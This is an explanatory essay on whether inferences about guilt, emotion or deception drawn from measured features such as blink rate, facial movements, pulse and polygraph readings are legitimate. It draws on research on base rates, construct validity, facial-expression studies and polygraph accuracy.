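# Does Basing an Inference on Measurable Features Make It Legitimate?

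## What is the claim that measurement removes bias?

People have long tried to tell from the face, voice or body what someone feels, intends or has done. Physiognomy, the practice of inferring character or moral worth from facial or bodily appearance, goes back to antiquity. The polygraph added measurements of pulse, breathing and sweat. Emotion recognition uses cameras, sensors and machine learning to automatically infer a person's emotion from the face, voice, body or physiology. Defenders of the newer methods often argue that a conclusion based only on measurements is free of the prejudices of human judges.

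Suppose a user uploads an interview clip to an AI assistant and asks for the probability that the man in it is guilty, "using only blink rate, gaze and jaw tension, not his race". The request is not careless. The user knows that race distorts judgements of guilt and has tried to keep it out. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An instrument records the features (numbers such as blinks per minute). They are nobody's opinion.
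2. No protected trait is among the inputs.
3. The same rule applies to everyone.

Therefore the result is unbiased, and one may rely on it.

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that law or ethics restricts as a reason for treating people differently. For example, an employer may not reject an applicant for being Muslim.

### Who has argued this way

The best-known statement of this claim comes from Wu and Zhang (2016), two computer scientists who trained classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) to separate photographs of convicted criminals from photographs of other men. They wrote that emotions, fatigue and past experience affect a human judge, whereas a classifier has "absolutely no subjective baggages". Their abstract describes the inference as "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers". They reported high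 accuracy, which *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes to faulty experimental design. Critics also challenged the objectivity claim. The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016) took it to mean that computers can't be racist because they are computers, and Calling Bullshit's *Case Study*, from a teaching site on misleading uses of data, interprets it similarly.

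Harrisburg University made a similar promise in a press release that it later withdrew. According to Input's *Researchers still foolishly think AI can predict criminality by looking at photos*, the release advertised software that would predict with "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias" whether someone was likely to be a criminal, based on a photo.

Accused people have also made this argument, with more at stake. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) describes "brain mapping", a test that Indian investigators have used since at least 2002. It looks in the brain's electrical activity for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. One man accused of murder in Gujarat protested that the investigation had been neither fair nor impartial, and that brain mapping and a polygraph were his only way to establish his innocence. Anyone who distrusts the police might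 understandably prefer such a test. The High Court of Gujarat has been sympathetic to using scientific tests to clear the innocent.

The complaint about human judges is sound. Listeners believe some speakers over others for reasons as irrelevant as good looks, as Chandler points out. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, cite research in which defendants who looked untrustworthy to observers received harsher sentences. Whether measurement removes this bias is a separate question, and governments are still spending money to answer it. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Пентагон запросил $30 млн на ИИ-полиграф с бесконтактными датчиками*, reports that the Pentagon has requested $30 million for Polygraph Next, a programme to vet staff with contactless sensors and machine learning. PCWPlus' *AI-jal turbózná fel a hazugságvizsgálót a Pentagon* raises the old objection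 that bodily reactions do not by themselves prove a lie.

### From signal to decision

Breaking the request about the interview clip into steps shows where that objection applies. A signal is something an instrument or camera records about a person, here the moving image of the man's eyelids. Software turns the signal into a feature, a number that a rule or model can use. It finds the eyelids in each frame, counts the closures, and divides by the length of the clip to get, say, 31 blinks per minute. A model then uses the features to produce a score for the target, the state or trait that somebody wants to know about and nobody has measured. Here the target is guilt. Finally, someone makes a decision about whether to charge the man or let him go.

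The instrument's objectivity extends only to the feature it measures. Two people who run the same software on the same clip will both get 31, whatever they think of the man, but counting doesn't make 31 a sign of guilt.

Inferring guilt from blinking also takes several steps. Chandler notes that such inferences often go beyond a mental state to something else, such as a past event. Here blinking has to indicate tension, tension has to indicate lying, and lying has to indicate that the suspect committed the crime. But the lights may be making him blink, he may be tense because he expects nobody to believe him, or he may be lying to hide an affair. Even if each step held four times in five, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

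Construct validity is social scientists' term for the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to capture. A stopwatch has high construct validity as a measure of running speed but hardly any as a measure of courage. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and that people must argue for it with evidence rather than treat it as a box to tick. They distinguish it from reliability, which is whether similar inputs yield similar outputs. Some products lack even reliability. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from McGill OSS, describes a face-reading app that classed the article's writer as a bear, then as a horse when he smiled in a new photograph taken in the same clothes and light.

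All three premises can hold and the inference can still be wrong, even when it concerns income, which is much easier to determine than guilt. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began when the person filed the claim. As Jacobs and Wallach recount from a Human Rights Watch investigation, a person who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. The system recorded real payments, used only their amounts and dates, and applied the same rule to every claimant. It still got the income wrong because the money received in a one-month window is not always the same as a monthly wage.

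A model usually learns to turn a measurement, such as 31 blinks, into a score from examples that somebody has labeled with the answers it should reproduce. A model trained on court verdicts learns to predict verdicts, and one trained on the impressions of people who watched the tapes learns to predict those impressions, which brings back the opinion that the user wanted to keep out. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a false arrest counts and an undetected crime does not. Some American healthcare models similarly use the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs, although people with equal needs but unequal access to doctors have very different costs.

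Wu and Zhang later accepted part of this criticism. In a reply to their critics, they called it "a serious oversight" to have taken convictions at face value, and they opposed any practical use of their classifiers. They also made their claim conditional, arguing that if the labels are free of human bias, nobody can deny that automated inference is more objective than human judgement. They added that machine learning could help to detect prejudice as well as reinforce it. This is a better argument than the original, which relied on computers not having moods or bad nights' sleep, but it depends on people producing unbiased labels.

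Even with perfect labels, the word "unbiased" would be ambiguous. Bias can mean prejudice, which is an attitude, or systematic error, which is a tendency to err in one direction. A classifier, like a bathroom scale, has no attitudes, but it can still err in one direction, and by more for some people than for others. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men overstated their height more often than women did, and by a larger amount. A rule that accepts every stated height treats everyone alike but makes bigger errors about men. Leaving race out of the inputs does not settle the matter either, because other features may carry information about a protected trait and act as proxies for it in the decision.

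### Reverse inference

Fear often raises the heart rate. In *Multicomponent approach reveals differences in affective responses among children and adolescents*, frightening material did so in every age group. But a raised heart rate does not necessarily mean fear, because climbing stairs, drinking coffee and other emotions also raise it. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies for the finding that anger usually does, and the experiment in *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script* found higher heart rates with anger, fear, surprise and happiness than with sadness or disgust.

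Psychologists and neuroscientists call arguing from the sign back to the state a reverse inference. As Barrett and colleagues explain, it requires the probability that a person is in some state given what the instrument shows. Experiments mostly provide the probability of the sign given the state. A researcher frightens people and counts how many hearts speed up, which gives P(raised heart rate | fear), the probability of a raised heart rate given fear. The person with the sensor wants P(fear | raised heart rate), and the two probabilities can differ greatly.

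Some invented figures show how far. A thousand people are waiting for an interview, and 50 of them are afraid. The base rate, the share of the people examined who really have the target state, is therefore 5%. A monitor flags 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the target state whom a test flags, is 80%. But it also flags 285 of the 950 who are not afraid, because they are angry or excited or have just run for the bus. The false positive rate, the share of people without the target state whom a test flags anyway, is 30%. In all the monitor has flagged 325 people, of whom 40 are afraid:

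P(raised heart rate | fear) = 40/50 = 80%

P(fear | raised heart rate) = 40/325 ≈ 12%

If the sensitivity stays at 80% and the other two figures change, the chance that a flagged person is afraid changes a great deal:

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 30% | 12% | 73% |
| False positive rate 5% | 46% | 94% |

Wu and Zhang made the same point against journalists who had read their results as near-certainty about individuals. They used a sensitivity of 89%, a false positive rate of 7% and a base rate of 0.36%, their figure for the Chinese crime rate. Among 10,000 men, the classifier would then flag 32 of the 36 offenders and 697 of the 9,964 others, so a flagged man would have a 4.39% chance of being an offender. The arithmetic is right, but its terms refer to different things. The sensitivity concerns men with convictions, the base rate is a crime rate,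 and the result is presented as the chance that a man will break the law.

The user asked for the probability that the man in the interview clip is guilty. That probability cannot be calculated from blink rate, gaze and jaw tension alone, however exactly the camera records them, because it also depends on how common guilt is among people like him. Someone has to choose whether to compare him with everyone who gives interviews or with everyone the police suspect of this crime, and that choice may change the answer more than the measured features do.

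Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, says that reverse inferences from brain scans are "not deductively valid" but can still provide some information. How much they provide depends on selectivity, which is how rarely the sign appears without the state. Barrett and colleagues set out four conditions for inferring an emotion from a facial movement. People in that emotional state must make the movement often enough, people in other states must mostly not make it, the pattern must hold outside the laboratory and in other populations, and there must be good reason to think that the movement reveals the emotion. Barrett and colleagues add that studies almost never address the last condition.

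A pattern that holds for a group may also fail to fit a particular member of it, which Chandler calls the group-to-individual problem. Perhaps 31 blinks a minute is high for the average man but normal for this one. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a system on the person it will later assess, but they cannot do this with only a single clip of a stranger.

### What "legitimate" has to cover

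An inference is legitimate if the evidence supports it, it does not unjustifiably burden a group, and it is acceptable for the use made of it. People who call an inference legitimate because it rests on measurements tend to treat these conditions as one, but an inference can easily meet one and fail another. A lottery that picked suspects by random number would favour no group but provide no evidence about who committed the crime. A voice test might detect nervousness well in most speakers but regularly misjudge people who stammer. If a headset could show an employer, accurately and equally for all staff, who was thinking of joining a union, its accuracy would be the main reason to object to it.

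Evidence can decide whether an inference has support, but fairness is harder to decide because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested idea, one with several understandings that sometimes conflict, and they argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values. One understanding is that the same rule should apply to everyone. Another puts more weight on whether innocent people in each group run the same risk of a false accusation. People who hold these different views may disagree about whether the same test is fair.

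Chandler argues that how reliable a new method should be depends on what it would replace. Courts have to judge who is telling the truth, so there is some case for a flawed test that does better than a juror's hunch. Even then, a court might refuse the test because it costs too much or because it hands the verdict to experts whom ordinary lawyers cannot effectively cross-examine. It also matters what would happen if nobody drew the inference. A car that counts its driver's blinks and sounds a chime when he seems drowsy will sometimes be wrong, but a false alarm only disturbs him briefly. If the same blink count helps to convict a man filmed in a clip, he may lose his liberty, even though nobody had to judge him from the clip.

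## Can emotion be read from the face or the body?

Inferring emotion from a face seems much more direct than inferring guilt from a blink, which takes several uncertain steps. Most people believe they can see anger in a scowl, and companies sell software that infers emotions from faces for use in hiring, market research and surveillance. If measurements can reveal any inner state, emotion should be one of the easier cases.

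### The common view

Such software rests on what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that each of a few basic emotions has its own facial configuration, a set of movements made together. The emotions usually listed are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On this view, people scowl when, and only when, they are angry, so a scowl identifies anger roughly as a fingerprint identifies a person. Psychologists who defend a version of this view allow for some variation. An angry man may narrow his eyes instead of widening them, or hide his anger from his boss. But they assume that a core pattern remains and is regular enough to diagnose the emotion.

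The list comes mainly from Paul Ekman, an American psychologist and the best-known advocate of reading emotion from faces. He tested the six emotions around the world in the 1960s, including among a remote population in New Guinea. Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt* reports that he chose them because they had visible expressions he could study. He left out shame and guilt, which he said have no obvious expressions.

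In one of Ekman's studies, he asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. Thirty-four American students then watched videotapes of nine of them and chose among six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry, 46% of the disgusted, 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful. Guessing would have scored about 17%. The Fore were acting, so the result suggests that they and the students partly shared an idea of what an angry face looks like. It doesn't show what the Fore do with their faces when they are angry. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in any small, remote society.

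Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen also gave researchers a way to measure faces, the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which they published in 1978. It divides visible movement into action units, each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and 45 is a blink. Coders train for many weeks, then go through a video and note which units appear and how strongly. One proposed face for anger is 4 + 5 + 7 + 23, which means lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips.

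FACS codes describe movements, not feelings. Barrett and colleagues call the system "purely descriptive" because coding a movement doesn't involve deciding whether it expresses anything. A coder who writes down 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 has recorded a feature. To infer "anger" from that code, someone has to consult a list that pairs codes with emotions, and researchers have published different lists. In one, anger requires a raised chin and lips pressed together, while in another it requires only lowered brows and tightened lids.

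Software can now do some of the coding of facial movements. Barrett and colleagues report that it matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms were tested on less controlled pictures, and accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates their ability, because most movements are absent from most pictures, so a program can be right very often by reporting none. On a stricter score from 0 to 1, which penalises both missed movements and invented ones, they stayed below 0.65. Programs may have improved since then, and an expert can check the movements they report by looking at the picture again, but nobody can check a report of "anger" that way.

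### How often angry people scowl

The review by Barrett and colleagues began when the editors of a psychology journal put together a panel of five authors who disagreed with one another. They spent two and a half years on it and read about 1,000 papers. When they disagreed, Barrett says, they widened the search for evidence. Their examples of a flawed approach include earlier experiments by two of the five, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, that used posed scowls and gasps as if these were the expressions of anger and fear.

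"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" judges the evidence by the four conditions described earlier, which it calls reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity. If a scowl is treated as a test for anger, reliability is the test's sensitivity, and high specificity means a low false positive rate. Following earlier researchers on both sides of the dispute, the paper counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

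The evidence for reliability was weak. The main source was a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett puts the figure for anger at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The rest of the time, angry people do something else, such as cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A later essay, Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, but this figure includes partial scowls.

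A scowl could be good evidence of anger even though most angry people don't scowl, provided that hardly anybody else does. Suppose that 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 are angry, and 25 of them scowl. If 5% of the other 900 also scowl, because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, that adds 45 people, and a scowling person has a 36% chance of being angry (25 out of 70). If only 1% of the others scowl, that adds 9 people, and the chance rises to 74% (25 out of 34).

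The false positive rate matters a great deal, but most of the studies do not report it, and Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for specificity. The examples they have are discouraging. People can produce the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, on purpose, even though it has a reputation as the sign of real happiness. Two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match found it in 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

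The meta-analysis has since been disputed. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, examined the same question more strictly. On a scale where 1 would mean that the predicted face always accompanied the emotion, the average was .13 for complete expressions coded with FACS, and .23 when they also included partial expressions and other coding systems. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

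A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepted the numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks faces and feelings are unrelated. But a correlation of .30 means that differences in emotion account for only about 9% of the differences in expression (0.30² = 0.09). An effect of that size can interest a psychologist studying whether a link exists and still be nearly useless to an interviewer trying to judge one person. A 2025 review, *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, cites both sides and describes the link as better than chance but "weak and variable".

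Most of these studies identify the emotion by asking people what they felt. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, and others do not notice them, so the link between face and feeling may be stronger than it appears. But anyone selling emotion recognition would need a better measure of emotion to prove that, and Barrett and colleagues found no objective one.

### The case for the face

Several psychologists think that Barrett and colleagues attacked a position nobody holds. Disa Sauter, of the University of Amsterdam, told Nature that she knew of no emotion scientist who believed in a rigid match between six emotions and six facial expressions. She and Jessica Tracy, of the University of British Columbia, want a richer list that divides happiness into joy, pleasure, compassion, pride and other emotions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist and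 leading defender of universal expressions, and Daniel Cordaro grant that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that people also signal emotion with the voice, gaze, head, body and touch, and that researchers must study these signals as they unfold.

Keltner's side also has far more data than it used to. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) tested whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar contexts. English-speaking raters in India attached emotion words to 186,744 YouTube clips lasting one to three seconds. A neural network trained on these ratings gave faces one of 16 labels, such as "pain", "doubt" or "surprise". A second network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, such as weddings and weight lifting. The team then counted which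 faces went with which contexts. Faces labelled "amusement" tended to appear with practical jokes, and those labelled "triumph" with sporting events. These associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

The second network might have relied partly on faces to classify the occasion in each video, so the researchers repeated the test with another three million videos, for which a network classified the occasion using only the words in titles and descriptions. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker. Keltner, in an article by Anwar for the University of California, said that the result supports Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans".

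Barrett replies in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* that the raters who labeled the faces all came from one country and had to choose from a list of emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl". The network then applied their reading of faces to everyone else. If the raters took a certain open-mouthed face for triumph, the network would label it triumph in Brazil and Norway too.

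A good part of the finding holds despite this objection. If someone replaced the 16 emotion words with the numbers 1 to 16, face number 7 would still tend to appear at the same kinds of event across the world, which would be odd if facial movements were arbitrary or purely local customs. But the finding would no longer include any claim about what the people were feeling. Alan Cowen, the study's first author, accepts this limit, saying "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He adds that the same face at a sporting event may go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

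*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later study from the same line of research, did ask people how they felt. It covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 21 dimensions of emotion in what the participants reported, and could predict at least 12 of them from facial movements. This is the best evidence here that faces carry information about well over six feelings. But it concerns patterns across thousands of reactions, and the researchers mention "massive individual differences" in experience. They also found that many facial movements that represented similar experiences differed in intensity between Japan and the West. A program that learned to judge amusement from the size of Americans' smiles could therefore misjudge Japanese viewers.

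Despite their quarrels, both camps accept that people's faces carry information and that the same emotion can look different in different people. Ekman, whose views have not changed, has written to several large software companies asking for evidence that their products work, and says he has had no answer. An employer who buys software that infers an applicant's emotion from his face alone cannot count on support from either camp.

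### Pulse, sweat and arousal

Bodily signals might reveal emotion more reliably than the face, since most people can fake a smile more easily than they can change their pulse. The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, breathing and sweating without conscious control. Its sympathetic division prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic division conserves energy. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, the sympathetic division is most active in emotions such as fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic in relief, contentment and sadness. A sensor that detected only which division was more active therefore could not distinguish fear from anger, or sadness from contentment.

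Some researchers expect finer distinctions. As *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* explains, they reason that if each emotion evolved to deal with a particular kind of challenge, it should prepare the body in its own way and so have its own pattern of changes. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis. Under this comparison, the patterns need not be identical every time, since real fingerprints vary with pressure and sweat and can still identify a person.

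A 2018 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, which Barrett and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive up to that time, found no specific set of bodily changes that reliably went with an emotion such as anger, even as a matter of probability. In anger, skin conductance (how well the skin carries a small electric current, which rises with sweating) can go up, go down or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues add that single studies often find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but the patterns change from study to study, even when the methods and the population are the same. A program could learn a pattern from one study, score well on that study's data, and fail on the next group of volunteers.

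The review of 134 studies mentioned earlier, in which anger usually raised the heart rate, is consistent with this. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* explains that the review counted a response as stable if it went in the same direction in a majority of studies. Anger, fear and happiness can all meet this standard, so a typical direction of change is much less than a fingerprint. The studies are also hard to compare because researchers variously showed films, asked people to recall an event or provoked them in person, and measured the response over periods from half a second to five minutes.

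This doesn't rule out bodily fingerprints. Barrett and colleagues allow that the patterns may depend on the situation, or that present instruments are too crude to detect them. But a company that says its wristband detects anger needs evidence that it does, and the current evidence supports a more modest claim. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow arousal (how activated or calm a person is), while heart rate is more closely related to whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

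A wrist sensor can therefore give a reasonable indication that its wearer is more aroused than he was ten minutes ago, if the room hasn't become hotter and he hasn't just climbed the stairs. His employer cannot tell from the reading that he is angry, because the same jump in skin conductance might come from a hostile question, a painful memory or an unexpected job offer. Someone who knows what happened at that moment can often guess which, but the guess then relies mostly on that knowledge.

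### What a model learns from its labels

A typical emotion recognition program learns from millions of images of faces and hundreds of hours of video, all labeled by emotion. Affectiva, a company in Boston, said it had used more than 7 million faces from 87 countries. The program learns to reproduce the labels, so its accuracy depends on where they came from.

Some emotion labels come from instructions. A researcher asks a volunteer to look angry, takes a photograph and files it under anger. The label correctly describes what the volunteer was asked to show, but the volunteer may not have felt angry. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces matched the predicted configurations much more often than spontaneous ones did. Poses also depend on the instructions. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants who worked from photographs of the standard expressions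 produced all the target emotions clearly, while those given only a scenario did so just for happiness and surprise.

Other labels come from observers, who look at a face and choose a word. According to Barrett, Westerners shown a posed face and a short list of emotion words choose the expected word about 85% of the time. That agreement depends largely on the list, since nobody can say that a scowling woman looks confused if the list contains no word for confusion. When experimenters offered other possibilities, participants described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled" and gasping ones as "pained". Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who could use any words they liked, called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry as well. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the sign of fear,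 as a threat to attack.

Observers also rely on the situation when they know it. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes an experiment with 604 photographs of professional actors playing out detailed scenes. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of volunteers rated the emotion in the written scenes, a second rated the faces alone, and a third rated each face together with its scene. The ratings of the faces alone did not reliably match the ratings of the same faces in context, and most of the emotional meaning came from the scene. Because the people photographed were acting, the experiment cannot show how faces move in real situations, but it does show that raters who see only a cropped face may label it differently from raters who know the situation.

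High accuracy on a benchmark can mean that a program matches the labels given by human observers, while a buyer expects it to mean that the program detects what people feel. Suppose observers watch 100 clips and label 40 of the people angry, but only 15 of the 40 were. A program that reproduces every label scores 100%, yet it is wrong about 25 of the 40 people it calls angry. To measure accuracy about feelings, researchers would need independent evidence of what each person felt. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, point out that the developers of several recognition tools have taken the match between feelings and faces for granted. Observers may also judge faces differently according to race, and a program trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

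Newer systems have the same problem. Many are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, images or both. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.68% accuracy for a system called FACET-VLM on recordings of 41 people who were reacting naturally. Natural reactions make a better test than posed faces, but the recordings are organised by task, with one task standing for happiness and another for disgust. If a volunteer found the disgust task funny, the system could correctly answer "amused" and be marked wrong. A further test, after training on a different set of faces, covered only these two tasks, and telling happiness from disgust is easier than telling anger from concentration.

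*Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) also used spontaneous expressions, from 82 students watching instructional videos. The researchers asked two small open models to classify 31,115 images as confused, distracted, happy, tired or neutral. The prompt defined each expression, so the models had to match a face to a description. A student who fits the description of "tired" may be bored or just have heavy eyelids.

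*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) examines a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7, and they agreed little with one another on most of the emotions. Taking the models' ratings from the text they write puts the models below the experts' level of agreement, while a better method puts them above it. This is an impressive result, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Because the people in the portraits aren't real, there is no feeling for the experts or the models to be right about, even if a more capable model gets closer to the experts' ratings.

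Such work can still be useful when one wants to know what observers think. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate, in their own languages, what each expression conveyed. A neural network found 28 dimensions of meaning in these ratings. The target here is how a face strikes other people, so agreement with them is the right test. An animator who wants her character to look worried to audiences in both China and Ethiopia could use such a model, even though the character has no feelings. Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, tested models on another target, the emotion that a picture evokes in the viewer, so a good score would not show that a model can tell what the person in the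 picture feels.

Facial measurements may also be useful when the question is narrow or the results can be averaged over many people. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh who reviewed the study of worldwide expressions, thinks facial cues could help measure the severity of a patient's depression in a clinical interview, though not pick out depressed people on the street. Aleix Martinez, one of Barrett's co-authors, concedes that software might estimate an audience's average response to an advertisement. Some viewers scowl because they are concentrating and others smile out of politeness, but if these habits are equally common among the viewers of two advertisements, they will not distort the comparison much. Averaging is not possible for one man in an interview clip, and he may be scowling because he is trying to remember a date.

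## Do heart rate, sweating and breathing show that someone is lying?

Lie detection requires less from bodily measurements than emotion recognition does. A polygraph examiner has to find out whether some questions disturb a person more than others do, but doesn't have to distinguish fear from anger. Because the examiner compares the person's reactions with one another, differences in people's normal pulse matter less. If bodily measurements can support a conclusion about guilt, the polygraph ought to be one of the best examples.

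### How the test works

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, and examiners do not claim that it measures lies. They believe these responses are stronger when a person lies than at other times, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists.

The most common polygraph test is the comparison question test. Suppose money has disappeared from an office safe. The examiner first goes over every question with the suspect and tries to convince him that the machine will expose any lie. The examiner may have the suspect lie about something trivial and then show him the reaction on the chart. Some examiners use trickery in this demonstration.

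The test usually has three relevant questions, such as whether the suspect took the money, and three comparison questions, such as whether he has ever stolen something small from an employer. The examiner wants the suspect to answer no to the comparison questions and to be lying, or at least unsure, when he does. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, explains in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate, that the examiner gets this denial by suggesting that anyone who admits to an earlier misdeed will look like the culprit.

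An innocent suspect should then react more strongly to the comparison questions, because he is lying about those and telling the truth about the safe. A guilty suspect lies both times but should react more strongly to the questions about the safe, because they threaten him more. In one common scheme, the examiner scores each pair of reactions from +3, for a much stronger reaction to the comparison question, to −3, for a much stronger reaction to the question about the safe. He scores every bodily signal each time the questions are asked, then adds up the scores. A total of +6 or more counts as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive.

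### Why an honest person can fail

This scoring works only if an innocent man worries more about a stapler he once took home than about a crime that could send him to prison, and some innocent people surely don't. The National Research Council points out that honest people can also fear being judged deceptive, and that this fear affects the responses the polygraph records. It also mentions evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if others already believe them guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

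If so, a test that never asks about race could still be harder on some races than others. There is little evidence either way. In one set of training examinations, a significantly higher share of the 81 truthful African American examinees failed than of the 320 truthful white examinees, but a separate set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy by race.

The examiner's opinions may also affect the result. In the debate with Vrij, Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who helped to introduce polygraph testing of sex offenders in Britain, says that O.J. Simpson badly failed two comparison question tests, and counts this in the method's favour. Vrij replies that an examiner who thinks a suspect is guilty will stress the relevant questions, making the suspect more likely to fail. The National Research Council found very little research on examiners' expectations. In one study, expectations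 changed how examiners scored unclear charts but not clear ones. In another, with only 28 examinations, expectations made no visible difference. Vrij's explanation is therefore plausible but poorly tested. Still, the examiner chooses the comparison questions and how to present them, and these choices partly determine the chart.

Grubin has a different explanation for why the test works. He says it detects how much a question matters to a person, and that things the person has done produce stronger responses than mere accusations. But an accusation of murder also matters a great deal to an innocent person.

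Guilty people can also try to pass, for example by biting their tongues during the comparison questions, which may strengthen their reactions to those questions and make them look innocent. Such tricks have let liars pass in some laboratory experiments, and a trained spy has more reason than most people to learn them.

### Testing for knowledge instead of lies

The concealed information test, which the American psychologist David Lykken developed in the 1950s, uses the same instrument without accusing anyone. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask how the burglar got in and read out a list: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony, a room on the second floor. Only the police and others who know about the crime can tell which answer is correct. If a suspect denies knowing anything about the crime but reacts most strongly to the correct answer on question after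 question, the examiner concludes that he is hiding something.

The logic is stronger because it allows for fear. An innocent suspect may be terrified throughout, but he has no reason to be more terrified of the bathroom window than of the balcony. An examiner can also calculate his chance of failing by bad luck. If a question has six equally plausible answers, he has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. The chance that he does so on both of two such questions is 1 in 36 (about 3%), and on all of three it is 1 in 216.

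The calculation fails if the suspect learned the details innocently. A newspaper may have printed them, a detective may have let them slip during questioning, or he may have found the body and been afraid to say so. It also fails if one answer is the obvious guess. Even a perfect test detects only knowledge of the crime, so someone still has to show how the suspect got that knowledge.

The concealed information test can also make the opposite error and clear a guilty person, such as a burglar who has forgotten, or never noticed, what the police ask about. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, note that many guilty people passed in the existing field studies, and that nobody has a good theory of which details culprits remember. They favour the rival comparison question test, but their criticism is reasonable. The test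 also requires several details that have stayed secret, and investigators seldom have them. Japan is the only country that uses it widely, and its roughly 5,000 tests a year would cover about 0.6% of the criminal cases investigated there in 2018.

Vrij calls the concealed information test the best polygraph test available. In the studies that the National Research Council reviewed, it was only slightly more accurate than other polygraph tests, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the case for it rests more on its logic than on measured accuracy.

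### How accurate is the polygraph?

The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies. Nearly all of them examined the comparison question test or the concealed information test, and all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The council's accuracy index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will get a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory data and 0.89 in the seven data sets from real investigations.

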